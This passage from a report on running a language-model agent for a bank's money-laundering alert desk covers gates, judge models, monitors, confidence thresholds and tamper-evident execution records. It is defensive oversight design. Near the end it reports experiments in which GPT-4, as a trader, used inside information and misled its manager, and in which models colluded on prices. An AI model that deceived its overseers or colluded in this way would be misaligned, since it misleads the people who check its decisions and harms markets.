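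But competent people vary too. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints each that they had compared about seven months earlier, without telling them they had seen the prints before. The examiners repeated about 90% of their definite conclusions, and most changes were to "inconclusive". The agents' decision agreement of 94–95% over three runs is equivalent to any two runs agreeing about 90% of the time, which is close to the examiners' figure, although the tasks are unrelated. Examiners can also reach the same conclusion by different paths. In *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations*, four examiners matched the same pair of prints after marking different details, and one marked only four corresponding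 points.

Banks' existing processes do not follow a single path either. *BPI Challenge 2017* (Van Dongen, 2017) contains a log of the online loan applications that a Dutch financial institution received in 2016. The 31,509 applications went through 4,047 different sequences of steps. Because the applications were all different, the log does not show how much staff would vary in handling the same one. But it does suggest that requiring an agent to follow one fixed path would be stricter than what a lender already accepts from its own process.

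The link between varied paths and mistakes could exist because difficult cases cause both. When Mehta compared questions of similar difficulty, the link weakened for every model and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The fingerprint examiners also changed their minds more often on comparisons they had rated difficult.

The bank can collect better evidence in three ways:

- **Check the variation against its procedures.** If different paths regularly skip required steps, the bank has a defect, whatever the error rate.
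- **Measure its analysts.** It can give them alerts they decided months ago, as Ulery and colleagues did with fingerprints, and record which screens they open. If the analysts vary as much as the agent on the same alerts, it is hard to call the agent's variation abnormal.
- **Fix the path and see what happens.** The bank can run labelled alerts through two versions of the agent. One chooses its own tool calls. In the other, the harness always makes the same three calls, using the registered name, before the model decides.

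The third test is the most informative because it changes the path while keeping the alerts the same. Missed suspicious payments are too rare for a quick comparison, so the bank would count wrong decisions of every kind. Khatchadourian's work suggests that a fixed workflow can be very repeatable. On a task that always required the same four lookups, two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, repeated both path and decision over eight runs in every case with complete records. If the fixed version of the alert agent makes no more mistakes than the free one, the bank should use it, since an inspector can check one path far more easily than dozens. If it makes more, the bank has a measured reason to let the agent choose its own path.

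## Limiting what the system can do

Testing will not find every mistake the agent can make, and launderers will look for the ones that remain. But the bank can restrict what the agent can do, so that some mistakes cause no harm however often the model makes them. Control engineers have long taken this approach with components they cannot verify.

### A complex controller with a simple monitor

In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the system while a simple monitor checks its commands. If the monitor finds a command unsafe, a simpler, verified controller takes over. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not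 add, delete or change any. A simple check then goes through the result once to confirm that the items are in order. If the result fails the check or arrives late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The system therefore always sorts correctly, even if the fast program is faulty.

Few tasks have results this easy to check. In flight control, a monitor often cannot determine whether a steering command is correct, but it can calculate whether the aircraft would remain stable after carrying it out. Simplex rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows the rest. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a second that uses the simpler, well-tried control laws of the 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the simpler one can handle.

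Limits on speed and angle, for example, can keep a drone from stalling. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, which is more likely in slow flight. If the wing stalls at 15 degrees, the monitor might intervene at 12 to leave room for sensor errors and the drone's response time. The limits work the same way whatever software is flying the drone.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269, turns this approach into an industry standard. It offers monitoring during operation as an alternative to assurance during design, for functions that developers cannot certify in the usual way. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain two of its rules, both of which are useful to a bank:

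- **The safeguards need the assurance level that the complex function would have needed.** If a failure of that function could be catastrophic, engineers must build the monitor, the switch and the fallback to the highest standard.
- **Every operating condition needs both a monitor and a fallback.** Where either is missing, engineers have to develop it or forbid operation in that condition.

At the alert desk, the language model is the complex controller, checks in the harness are the monitor, and the analysts' queue is the fallback. ASTM allows a person to be the fallback.

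### Six limits, from strongest to weakest

The bank can choose from several kinds of limit. In the table below, a schema is a machine-readable description of the form an output must have.

| Limit | What it guarantees | What it costs | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld credentials | The agent cannot carry out the action, whatever the model outputs | Someone else has to do that work | Another system logs an action that should have been impossible |
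| Fixed workflow | Required steps happen in the required order | Less freedom to follow up unusual cases | Runs stop midway, or unusual cases get routine treatment |
| Output schema | The output has the right form | Retries and rejected outputs | Invalid outputs increase, unless the harness hides them behind a default |
| Rule-based gate | No action breaks a rule that the code states correctly | Writing and maintaining rules, and some good actions refused | Refusals increase if a rule is too strict, but a missing rule leaves no sign |
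| Second model as judge | Nothing in a single case | Model calls, delay and good actions refused | Labelled tests or re-examined cases reveal wrong verdicts |
| Confidence threshold | Nothing in a single case | More alerts for analysts | Investigators find mistakes among high-confidence decisions |

### Withheld credentials

The bank permits the agent's account only to read three data sources and record a decision on an alert. If a launderer used the payment reference to hide an instruction to release a payment, the payment system would refuse the agent's request. Leaving the payment tool out of the prompt would be weaker protection, because if the harness still held a working password, a fault or another tool could give the agent access to the payment system.

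Credentials cannot prevent harm that falls within the agent's job, such as a wrong dismissal. Separate limits can also add up to more than the firm intended. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000, where one may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. If each checks only its own limit, they can spend $105,000 between them. Sterling suggests having the agents submit proposed actions to a single component that can read the overall state and refuse any action that would break a shared rule.

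The alert desk has the same problem if the bank runs many copies of its agent at once. If a launderer splits €90,000 into ten transfers of €9,000, ten copies might each dismiss one. A limit on the total value the agent may dismiss for one customer therefore needs a shared record, which the harness updates one decision at a time.

### Fixed workflows

In a fixed workflow, the harness chooses the next step instead of the model. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested how much more consistent this makes an agent. Two small open models each performed two invented tasks 100 times in each arrangement. The tasks were calculating expected losses on 12 loans and classifying ten contract clauses. In the fixed workflow, the harness led the model through four steps, allowed one tool at each, checked the tool's output and limited the number of retries. The table gives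 the share of runs whose complete record exactly matched the most common one.

| Task and model | Free agent | Fixed workflow | Fixed workflow and plan schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen 2.5 7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract, Qwen 2.5 7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract, Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

The fixed workflow alone made repeatability significantly worse in both contract cases. Dhage found that the tools, their order and the final outputs already agreed almost perfectly across runs. The remaining variation was in a plan that the model wrote in its own words before starting. One run might have "load_document" where another had "Load Document", and an exact comparison counted these as different.

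Dhage then required the model to write its plan in a fixed schema, and the harness rejected any plan that did not match the workflow. The scores rose to 98% or more, partly because the harness now stored the approved list of steps instead of the model's wording. The 2% shortfall came from two runs in which the model failed to call a required tool.

The full arrangement used 15–17% fewer tokens than the free agent, but its effect on speed depended on the model. Qwen finished 14–25% faster, while Gemma took 41–47% longer, probably because it needed more attempts to produce a valid plan. Both models had succeeded in at least 97% of runs before Dhage added any restrictions, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a fixed workflow makes a weak agent more accurate.

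If the bank's harness makes the sanctions check on the registered name before it calls the model, no run can skip that check. The bank could make all three lookups compulsory in this way and still let the model make extra ones, such as a second search under a trading name.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) gives a general reason for this mixture. Variation does little harm while it affects only working material, but a check has to come before a result becomes official or anything irreversible happens. An extra lookup at the alert desk changes nothing outside the run, but dismissing an alert may let the money leave the bank, so the bank needs a gate before a dismissal takes effect.

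### Schemas and gates in ordinary code

A schema for the alert agent might require a decision field containing one of three words and a list of the tool results that support the decision. It would reject "probably dismiss", but it would not catch a wrong decision in the correct format. After a rejection, the harness should not fill in a default decision, as Khatchadourian's older harness did. It should send the alert to an analyst and record "invalid output" as a separate result, so that someone notices if invalid outputs become more frequent.

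A gate can also check the substance of an action. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates for an airline agent. Before a tool call changes a record, ordinary code reads the database and checks the call against an explicit rule, such as which reservations are eligible for cancellation. The gate either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. It doesn't change any data or call a model.

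The bank could place such a gate in front of every dismissal and require five things:

1. The sanctions check ran on the registered name and found no match.
2. All three tools returned a result without an error.
3. The risk score is 90 or below.
4. The alert's type is on the approved list.
5. The total value dismissed for this customer stays under the bank's limit.

If any of these is false, the alert goes to an analyst. When the bank ran the furniture importer's alert five times, one run skipped the risk score and ended in "dismiss", which the gate would have stopped.

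The gate must take its facts from the original sources. If it accepted the supplier's name from the model's tool request, a search under the wrong name would satisfy the first condition. Nagarajan and colleagues similarly argue that a monitor on an aircraft should not rely on data until another component has checked it.

A gate enforces the rule as coded, even if the programmer got it wrong. If someone typed 900 instead of 90, the third condition would never block anything, and the lack of refusals might look like good news. The bank can test for this by submitting dismissals that the gate should refuse. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, did something similar with an agent that writes briefings on Korean companies. They broke one valid case in seven ways, and each time the check meant to catch that fault did so.

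Software can help write the rules. *NOMOS* (2026) uses a language model once to turn a written policy into rules, then uses a gate made of ordinary code to apply them to every call. In simulated banking tasks, the gate refused every call that carried an attacker's account number. In another test, the gate and a model-based checker did not differ significantly in how many tasks the agent completed, although the checker made 347 model calls during the tasks and the gate made none. When the checker used a local model, the share of tasks that succeeded in all five attempts was 16 percentage points lower than with the gate. This difference would matter to a bank that does not want to send customer data to an outside vendor.

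### What checks in code achieved

Ahn and Kim also measured how well checks in code work when the model changes. They ran 30 questions three times on each of three models, or 270 runs in all. The rules that the harness enforced, including bans on investment recommendations and on internal identifiers, held in every run. But only 198 runs passed every check. The other 72 failed on content that the model had to write and the harness could not guarantee, such as source references or required sections.

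A separate experiment compared three ways to enforce the rules using one model, with 120 runs each. In 30 of those runs, the model was given a question designed to provoke a violation.

| Arrangement | Runs with a violation that reached the reader | Runs with a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt only | 30 | 120 |
| External filter that can pass, edit or refuse an answer | 0 | 88 |
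| Checks in the harness, with a fallback answer | 0 | 120 |

All 30 baited questions in the first row succeeded, which is strong evidence against relying on prompts. The row also shows that a "usable" answer could still break the rules.

The gap between the other two rows is probably due more to the fallback than to where the checks sit. When the harness rejected an answer, it substituted one from a template that used approved statements and no model, while the filter could only edit or refuse. Of the 32 runs the filter blocked, 28 were baited questions, which many firms would be happy to refuse, and only 4 were among the 90 ordinary runs. The filter was ordinary code, so the experiment does not show how a second model would have performed in its place.

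### A second model as judge

Some rules are hard to write as code. For example, an investigator may want to know whether a payment makes sense for a furniture importer. A second model can at least attempt that judgement.

Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* compared models that judge each proposed change before it takes effect, using 90 simulated banking tasks with three attempts at each. Every arrangement used code for structural checks, such as confirming that a tool call has valid arguments. Two arrangements also used a judging model.

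| Arrangement | Runs that completed the task, out of 270 | Outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Structural checks only | 121 | 10 |
| Plus the agent's own model as judge | 81 | 7 |
| Plus a different model that picks a verdict from a fixed list | 70 | 7 |

The order would stay the same whatever the outcomes of the unknown runs. But many refusals were caused by input size, not the judges' opinions. The harness withheld any input above 90,000 bytes from the judge and counted it as a refusal. This happened to 259 of 916 proposals in the second arrangement and 222 of 864 in the third. A run ended after three refusals. When the agent's own model was the judge, 71 runs ended this way, and in 67 of them every refusal was due to size. With the other judge, the same was true of 57 of 108 runs.

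The experiment therefore shows that a model-based gate can greatly reduce how much work gets completed, and that an ordinary detail such as a size limit can cause much of the loss. It does not show which arrangement was safer, because some refusals may have prevented harmful actions and nobody independently labelled the actions as right or wrong.

The agent's reasoning may also sway a judge. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, the agent proposed a customer referral after the offer had expired. The judge with the fixed list approved it in 18 of 20 attempts when its input included the agent's rationale, and in 1 of 20 without it. Removing the rationale also shortened the input, so length could also explain the difference. The other judge blocked all 40 attempts. The bank should test its judge with and without the agent's closing paragraph, and leave the paragraph out unless it helps.

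Speed matters less at the alert desk. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compares two model-based gates on 64 ordinary tasks. With one, review took 1.33 seconds per task and the agent completed 51 tasks. With the other, review took 4.80 seconds per task and the agent completed 57, though the difference in completed tasks could be chance. At the slower speed, judging 2,000 alerts would take under three hours of computing time a day. Refusals of good decisions would cost the bank far more, because each would take 20 minutes of an analyst's time.

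### Why two models may miss the same payment

A judge helps only when it catches mistakes that the agent makes, and alerts that are hard for one model are often hard for the other. Suppose that one suspicious alert in ten is hard, and that each model independently misses 20% of the hard alerts and none of the others. Each model then misses 1 in 50 suspicious alerts overall. Both miss 4% of the hard alerts, or 1 in 250 of all suspicious alerts. That is ten times the 1 in 2,500 expected if their mistakes were unrelated across all suspicious alerts.

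In general, if $\theta$ is the probability that either model misses a particular alert, and $p$ is its average over all suspicious alerts, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The variance term is zero only if every alert is equally hard. Even this formula is optimistic, because it assumes that the two models err independently on any given alert. But they may have been trained on much the same text, and they receive the same tool results. If the sanctions database lacks a supplier's alias, neither model can find it there.

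Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that two systems fail independently. Rare, difficult cases can be so numerous that testers meet very few of them. Bloomfield and Rushby compare two systems that each fail seriously once in a million uses. The first has 100 faults that each appear once in 100 million uses. The second has 100,000 faults that each appear once in 100 billion uses. After a billion uses, testers will have found practically all the faults in the first system and about 1% of those in the second.

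Safeguards inside the same model are even less independent. If the model misreads a payment, its internal safeguards rely on the same misreading, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend external checks.

An imperfect second layer can still be worthwhile. In a nuclear power station, a limitation system acts when the plant approaches the edge of its safe range, and a separate shutdown system stops the reactor if that fails. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, which engineers have assured to a high standard. The limitation system makes disruptive and expensive shutdowns rarer. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's summary of an earlier paper by Sha, also concludes that a simple, reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity. The bank could use a judge to catch some bad dismissals, but it should claim a lower miss rate only after testing the agent and judge together.

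### Confidence thresholds and calibration

The bank could also let the agent abstain. Each decision would come with a confidence score, and any alert with a score below a threshold would go to an analyst. The score might be a number the model writes, a probability calculated from its tokens, or the share of repeated runs that agree.

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the decisions are right. For every value $c$,

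$$P(\text{decision is correct} \mid \text{score} = c) = c$$

To check this, the bank groups labelled alerts by score and counts the correct decisions in each group. If only 880 of 1,000 decisions with a score of 95% are correct, the agent is overconfident. Calibration alone is not enough. At this bank, 98% of alerts are innocent, so a program that gave every alert a 98% chance of being innocent would be perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting them.

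The bank's limit also requires very high confidence in each dismissal. With 40 suspicious alerts a day and a limit of 1 miss in 1,000, the agent can miss no more than 0.04 a day on average. If it dismisses 1,600 alerts a day, no more than 1 dismissal in 40,000 can be wrong. If all 1,600 had a calibrated score of 99.9%, the agent would miss an average of 1.6 suspicious alerts a day, which is 40 times the limit.

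Confirming a rate of 1 in 40,000 would take about 120,000 dismissals without a mistake. That is 75 days of traffic, the same as for a test without a threshold. The bank also has to choose the threshold using one set of alerts and test it on another, because a threshold that suits one set unusually well may do worse on new alerts.

A threshold can still reduce errors. If the agent abstains on the least certain 20% of alerts, and half of its wrong dismissals fall in that group, the number of wrong dismissals halves. Analysts then have 400 more alerts to review each day, which is about 17 people's work at 20 minutes per alert. The remaining mistakes have high confidence scores. They may be concentrated in one type of alert, such as a new payment scheme that the model classes as ordinary, so the bank should check calibration separately for each type and repeat the check whenever the model changes.

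### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

Engineers can measure the boundary at which an aircraft stalls, but misleading advice has no such boundary. Suppose a bank's chatbot correctly tells a customer that a fund has gained value in each of the past five years. That could mislead someone who needs the money next month but be adequate for a professional investor. Code can block the phrase "guaranteed return", but a paraphrase will get past it. Another model could assess the meaning, but Bloomfield and Rushby reserve strong assurance for guards that do not themselves depend on AI.

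A drone usually approaches a stall gradually, so its monitor can act early, but an agent can go from a harmless lookup to a harmful dismissal in one step. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes how to adapt such safety methods to language models as an open question. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of AI advice for industrial plants, borrows the separation between an untrusted model and an independent check, but states that it does not inherit the formal guarantees.

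Refusing an action is not always safe either. An aircraft in flight, unlike a train, cannot stop when it develops a fault. At the alert desk, blocking a dismissal is fairly safe because an analyst then reviews the alert. Blocking an escalation could let a suspicious payment go through, so the gate should never block one. Blocking the payment itself might leave the importer's supplier unpaid for a week.

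The fallback also has limited capacity. Sha requires it to act in time, however badly the complex part fails. If the harness rejected every decision one morning, 2,000 alerts would take about 83 analysts a full day to review. The bank has to decide beforehand which alerts come first, which payments it will hold, and how many rejections it can handle before it suspends the agent and brings in more staff.

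The agent needs a way to continue after a refusal. SAIF Autonomy's *Safe Experimentation With LLM Controlled UAVs* (2025) describes a drone that a language model steered through a narrow air corridor while a monitor made many small corrections. One resulting requirement was that the model must handle refused commands. *Soteria* (2026) checks a whole plan against the rules before the agent uses any tool. If the harness then blocks a call, Soteria looks in that plan for another route. At the alert desk, an agent that keeps retrying could find a gap in the rules, so the bank might allow one correction and then send the alert to an analyst.

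The number of refusals is itself useful evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend tracking minor breaches as early warnings, such as a self-driving car coming within a metre of a pedestrian without hitting anyone. If the gate normally stops three dismissals a day and one day stops 40, the gate may have caught every bad one, but the bank should still find out what changed.

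## Recording each run

If the gate stops 40 dismissals in one day instead of the usual three, someone has to review those runs to find the cause. They can do that only if the bank has kept an execution record of each run, which stores its inputs, model outputs, tool calls and decision.

### Why investigators can use a flight recorder

The US National Transportation Safety Board's guide *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* describes the two recorders on a large airliner. One records voices and other sounds in the cockpit, and the other keeps the latest 25 hours of measurements such as altitude, airspeed and heading. New aircraft must record at least 88 kinds of measurement, and some record more than 1,000.

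Both recorders usually sit in the tail, where they are most likely to survive a crash. They can withstand a deceleration of 3,400 g for 6.5 milliseconds and a fire of 1,100 °C for half an hour. They are designed to protect the data rather than the recorder, as the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Black box flight recorders* points out, so the casing can be wrecked as long as the memory inside is readable.

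A bank has to protect its records of each run from deletion, editing and server failures, so it should keep them in storage that runs separately from the agent and that the agent's developers cannot alter. The harness should send each event there as it happens, because a record saved only at the end would be lost if the run crashed halfway.

Investigators also have to be able to read the data that survives. A flight recorder stores raw numbers, so the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires documentation for converting them into real measurements. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (2023) recommends that reports on recorder data cite the exact version of the document that describes the data layout. The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, found that some operators' documents were incomplete, outdated or missing, which sometimes delayed the investigators' work significantly.

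The alert desk could easily have the same problem. The furniture importer's risk score was 64 out of 100. If the bank later starts scoring out of 1,000, someone who reads only "64" in an old record will think the risk was negligible. Each record should therefore name the version of its format, and the bank has to keep the description of every old version.

Even a readable recorder can lack information investigators need. The NTSB's *Install Crash Resistant Recorders* calls for cameras in cockpits because video would have helped investigators determine what the crews did in several recent crashes. The bank should decide which questions it will want to answer before deciding what to record.

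### The fields of an execution record

In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct one decision from the records alone. For a trading agent, they look for five things: time-stamped inputs, the agent's stated reasoning, a link between each order and its purpose, the model version and configuration, and any human involvement. The studies they reviewed recorded at most three of the five.

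*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) also usefully separates what the model proposed, what the software ran, and what changed as a result. These can differ. For example, the model might request a sanctions check on a supplier's full name, but the software might cut the name to 30 characters before searching. If only the request were recorded, the search would look correct.

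A record for the importer's alert could contain the following:

| Field | Entry for this alert | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Alert 0412, run 1, 9 March 2026, record format 3 | Which run is this, and which document explains the fields? |
| Configuration | Versions of the model, prompt, tools and harness, with the settings as sent | Did the approved agent handle the alert? |
| Input | Payment of €48,000 to a new supplier, and the full prompt for each of the four passes | What did the model receive? |
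| Model outputs | Three tool requests and a closing paragraph, word for word | What did the model propose? |
| Tool calls | 10:42:07, sanctions check on the registered name, list of 8 March: no match<br>10:42:09, customer profile: low risk, usual payments €5,000–15,000<br>10:42:10, risk score: 64 | What did the harness run, and what came back? |
| Gate | Not applied, because its rules cover only dismissals | Which rules did the harness check? |
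| Decision | "Investigate", from the model's output | Did the model produce the decision, or did the harness fill it in? |
| Effect | Analysts' queue confirmed receipt at 10:42:15 | Did the decision take effect? |
| Human action | Analyst 17 closed the alert at 14:20, with reasons | Who took responsibility? |
| Seal | Hash of the previous record, and a signature | Has anyone altered the record? |

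The analyst acts hours after the run ends, so the entry for that action has to be a new record with the same alert number, rather than an addition to the finished record.

The harness should copy the settings from the request it sends, not from its own configuration file, to avoid false entries like the zero temperatures in Khatchadourian's logs. It should also write "none" when there is nothing to record. Khatchadourian notes that an empty list of tool calls can mean the agent used no tools, which cannot be established from a missing list.

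Developers often overlook times and approvals when they log an agent's runs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study that ran existing agent logs through an automated rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, so the checker could not distinguish approved actions from unapproved ones and flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

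Agents that work for hours need more fields, because their harness shortens old text and may save notes for later runs. An instruction can disappear when text is shortened, or a false statement from a web page can end up in the notes. Shah and Kathrotia record the text before and after each such step, and where the text came from. They tested this on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a planted fault. They detected 16.7% of the faults from a log of tool calls alone and 98.3% from their full record. They designed both the faults and the record, so the gap may be smaller in practice. The alert agent doesn't need these fields yet, because it starts each alert afresh and makes only a few calls, but it will need them if the bank lets it keep notes.

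### How a hash chain reveals tampering

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has altered the record since the run. A hash function helps with this. It turns a file of any length into a short code, and changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different code. In practice, nobody can find two files with the same code. A hash chain uses these codes to tie records together:

1. The recorder calculates the hash of record 1, which begins with "a41f".
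2. It writes that hash into record 2, then calculates the hash of record 2, which begins with "7c09".
3. It writes "7c09" into record 3, and continues in the same way.
4. Months later, someone changes record 2 from "dismiss" to "investigate". The hash of record 2 now begins with "e3b8", but record 3 still contains "7c09".
5. An inspector recalculates the hashes and finds the mismatch.

The culprit could try to hide the change by updating record 3, but that changes record 3's hash, so record 4 no longer matches. Every later record would need a new hash too. Signatures make this harder. The recorder signs each record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone without the secret key can't sign the altered records.

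However, an administrator who controls the recorder may have that key. The bank can guard against this by regularly giving the latest hash to someone outside the bank. If it sends the hash to its external auditor every evening, nobody can rewrite yesterday's records without contradicting the auditor's copy.

The system built by Bindschaedler and colleagues groups events into batches of 100. It combines their hashes in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one hash is left for the whole batch. An inspector can confirm that an event belongs to the batch using only seven other hashes, without seeing the other 99 events. The system then publishes a hash covering this batch and all earlier ones on a public blockchain. The researchers tampered with an invented log of 10,000 events at ten positions and counted how often each arrangement detected the tampering.

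| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and published hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the last event because no later event contained its hash. The last row covers an operator who shows different logs to different inspectors. Each log is internally consistent, so an inspector can detect the deception only by comparing their log with a copy the operator does not control.

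The bank probably doesn't need a blockchain, although publishing hashes for 100,000 events on a low-cost one would cost about $2.30. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend using a blockchain for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party, but a bank and its regulator can agree on an auditor or a timestamping service.

None of this prevents false records from being written in the first place. An attacker who takes over the recorder cannot secretly change records the auditor already holds, but can write false ones from then on.

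### Events that nobody recorded

A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that never reached the recorder. Suppose an old piece of code lets the agent dismiss alert 0413 without calling the recorder. The next record, for alert 0414, contains the hash of the record for 0412. Every hash matches and every signature is valid, because nobody deleted a record. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system does not aim to guarantee completeness.

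Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, make this weakness part of their mathematics. They consider an attacker who tries to produce a record that passes every check even though the run broke a rule, for example by taking an action the gate had refused. They assume that the gate and the recorder keep their signing keys safe. The attacker's chance of success is then at most

$$\text{negligible} + \epsilon_{\text{record}} + \epsilon_{\text{inputs}} + \epsilon_{\text{clock}}$$

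The negligible part covers the cryptographic assumptions: nobody can forge a signature or find two records with the same hash. The other three terms cover deployment assumptions, which depend on how the firm builds and runs its system:

- $\epsilon_{\text{record}}$ is the chance that a change takes effect without first entering the record.
- $\epsilon_{\text{inputs}}$ is the chance that something influenced a step but is missing from its list of inputs, such as an exchange rate that a tool looked up.
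- $\epsilon_{\text{clock}}$ is the chance that the recorder's clock runs backwards.

Better cryptography does not solve any of these three problems. If one decision in 10,000 bypasses the recorder, a bank with 2,000 alerts a day will fail to record one decision every five days on average, whatever hash function it uses.

To fix the first problem, Rhodes and Kang propose giving only one component the credentials to make changes. Before it changes anything, that component has to send an event to the recorder and wait for a signed confirmation. If nothing else can make changes, every change has a record. At the alert desk, the case database would accept decisions from only one service account. The forgotten code could still try to dismiss alert 0413, but the database would reject the request. If the recorder broke down, alerts would wait or go to analysts.

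This rule lets an inspector assess whether the record is complete by checking who holds the password. It still fails if the password leaks or an administrator can edit the database directly. It also covers only changes, so it misses lookups such as sanctions checks. The bank could include these by giving the same component the credentials for lookups. Because the component records each change before making it, a crash between the two steps leaves a record of a change that never happened, so the component also has to record the result.

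The cost is small. In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, the checks and records added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run.

### The deletion test

Repeated runs cannot reveal missing events either, as Khatchadourian showed with a deliberate test in *DFAH-Bench*. Two small models each worked through eight invented accounting cases three times, for 48 runs in total. Four cases required three lookups, and the other four supplied all the figures in the prompt. The decisions and full paths were always identical across each model's three runs of a case.

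Khatchadourian then made two damaged copies of every record, one without the first tool call and one without any tool calls. Agreement stayed at 100% because all the records were missing the same thing. He tried three other checks.

| Check | First call missing | All calls missing | False alarms on intact records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record has a valid format | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| The required tool names are present | 24 of 48 | 24 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
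| The record matches a separate log | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The format check accepted even the empty records because an empty list is valid. The check on tool names caught the damage only in cases that required lookups. In the other cases, the models had made unnecessary lookups, so no rule listed the missing calls.

The part of the software that carries out tool calls produced the separate log, and it records each call before the main record exists. But both logs ran inside the same program, and Khatchadourian warns that a call missing from both would go unnoticed. The test shows that comparing logs can work, but not how often real records lose calls.

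The bank can do better by using logs from systems the agent's team does not run. The sanctions database can keep its own list of searches, and the case system its own list of closed alerts. Software can match both lists against the execution records each night. If a search is missing from the execution records, the recorder missed something. It is more worrying if the records show a search that the database never logged, because the agent may have dismissed an alert after a check that never ran.

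### The model's own account

The importer's record includes a closing paragraph, generated by the model, that gives the size of the payment as the reason for "investigate". The model generated this paragraph as it generates any other text, so nothing guarantees that it accurately describes the calculation behind the decision.

Ren and colleagues review several experiments in which the reasons a model gave did not match what drove its behaviour. In one, GPT-4 played a stock trader who was under pressure and learned inside information. In most runs it used this information to trade, then usually gave its manager a different reason. In another, language models classified financial data and then listed the inputs that had mattered most, but the lists did not match the inputs that drove the answers. *Faithful yet Collusive*, a September 2026 study in which models set prices in a simulated market,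 found that honest-looking reasoning did not guarantee good behaviour. The model that colluded most stated its intention openly, although its reasoning was otherwise unfaithful. The model with the most faithful reasoning still charged more than the competitive price.

Training can widen the gap between a model's written explanation and the process that led to its decision. Ren and colleagues point out that some trading models learn from rewards for profitable or well-structured answers. Such training favours text that earns a reward, whether or not it describes that process.

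Researchers disagree about whether to store this text at all. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out, because it varies between versions, may contain private data, and may come with contract terms that forbid logging it. Ren and colleagues keep it as a claim to test. For the alert desk, keeping the closing paragraph makes more sense, because an analyst may have read it and relied on it. The bank should label it as the agent's account and test it in two ways:

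- **Facts.** If the paragraph mentions a clean sanctions check, the tool calls should include that check and its result.
- **Causes.** If the paragraph blames the size of the payment, the bank can run the alert 20 times with €48,000 and 20 times with €8,000. If "investigate" is equally common in both, size was probably not the reason. If it becomes much rarer, size did matter, though other things may have mattered too.

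When an inspector wants a plain-language explanation, someone at the bank can write it from the record and cite an entry for every statement.

### Privacy, storage and retention

An execution record of this kind contains a lot of personal data, most of it about innocent people. With 1,960 alerts a day about innocent people, the bank would build up about 3.6 million detailed files in five years. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires firms to limit personal data to what they need. It also gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, but a hash chain depends on never erasing anything.

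The bank needs to keep a copy of what the model received, or use a source system that keeps every past version of the customer's profile. Storing only a link to the profile would reduce the duplication, but an investigator who followed it would see the current version, which may have changed since the run.

The bank can compromise by recording each run in full and restricting who can see the record. Cockpit voice recordings are handled in a similar way. The recorder captures everything the pilots say, but US law forbids the NTSB from releasing any of the audio, so the public gets only a transcript of the relevant parts.

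Bindschaedler and colleagues do this with encryption. The chain contains only hashes and basic details such as the time and the tool name. The full content is stored elsewhere, with each event encrypted under its own key. An inspector who asks about three alerts receives the keys for their events and cannot read any others. Destroying a key makes the content unreadable but leaves the chain intact.

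However, the system calculates the individual keys from a key for the whole batch, so deleting one customer's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists. The bank would also have to destroy the batch key and protect the remaining events with new keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies the GDPR, since the basic details might still identify someone.

Hashes can also leak information. If the chain contained the plain hash of an account number, someone could calculate the hash of every possible account number and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes, which nobody can calculate without a secret key.

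Storage is a smaller problem for this bank. Even at a generous 100 kilobytes per run, 2,000 runs a day add up to about 365 gigabytes over five years, which fits on one ordinary drive. Storage becomes expensive for agents that operate a computer screen. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that the screenshots from a thousand steps can take up hundreds of megabytes or more, compared with about half a megabyte for the text records.

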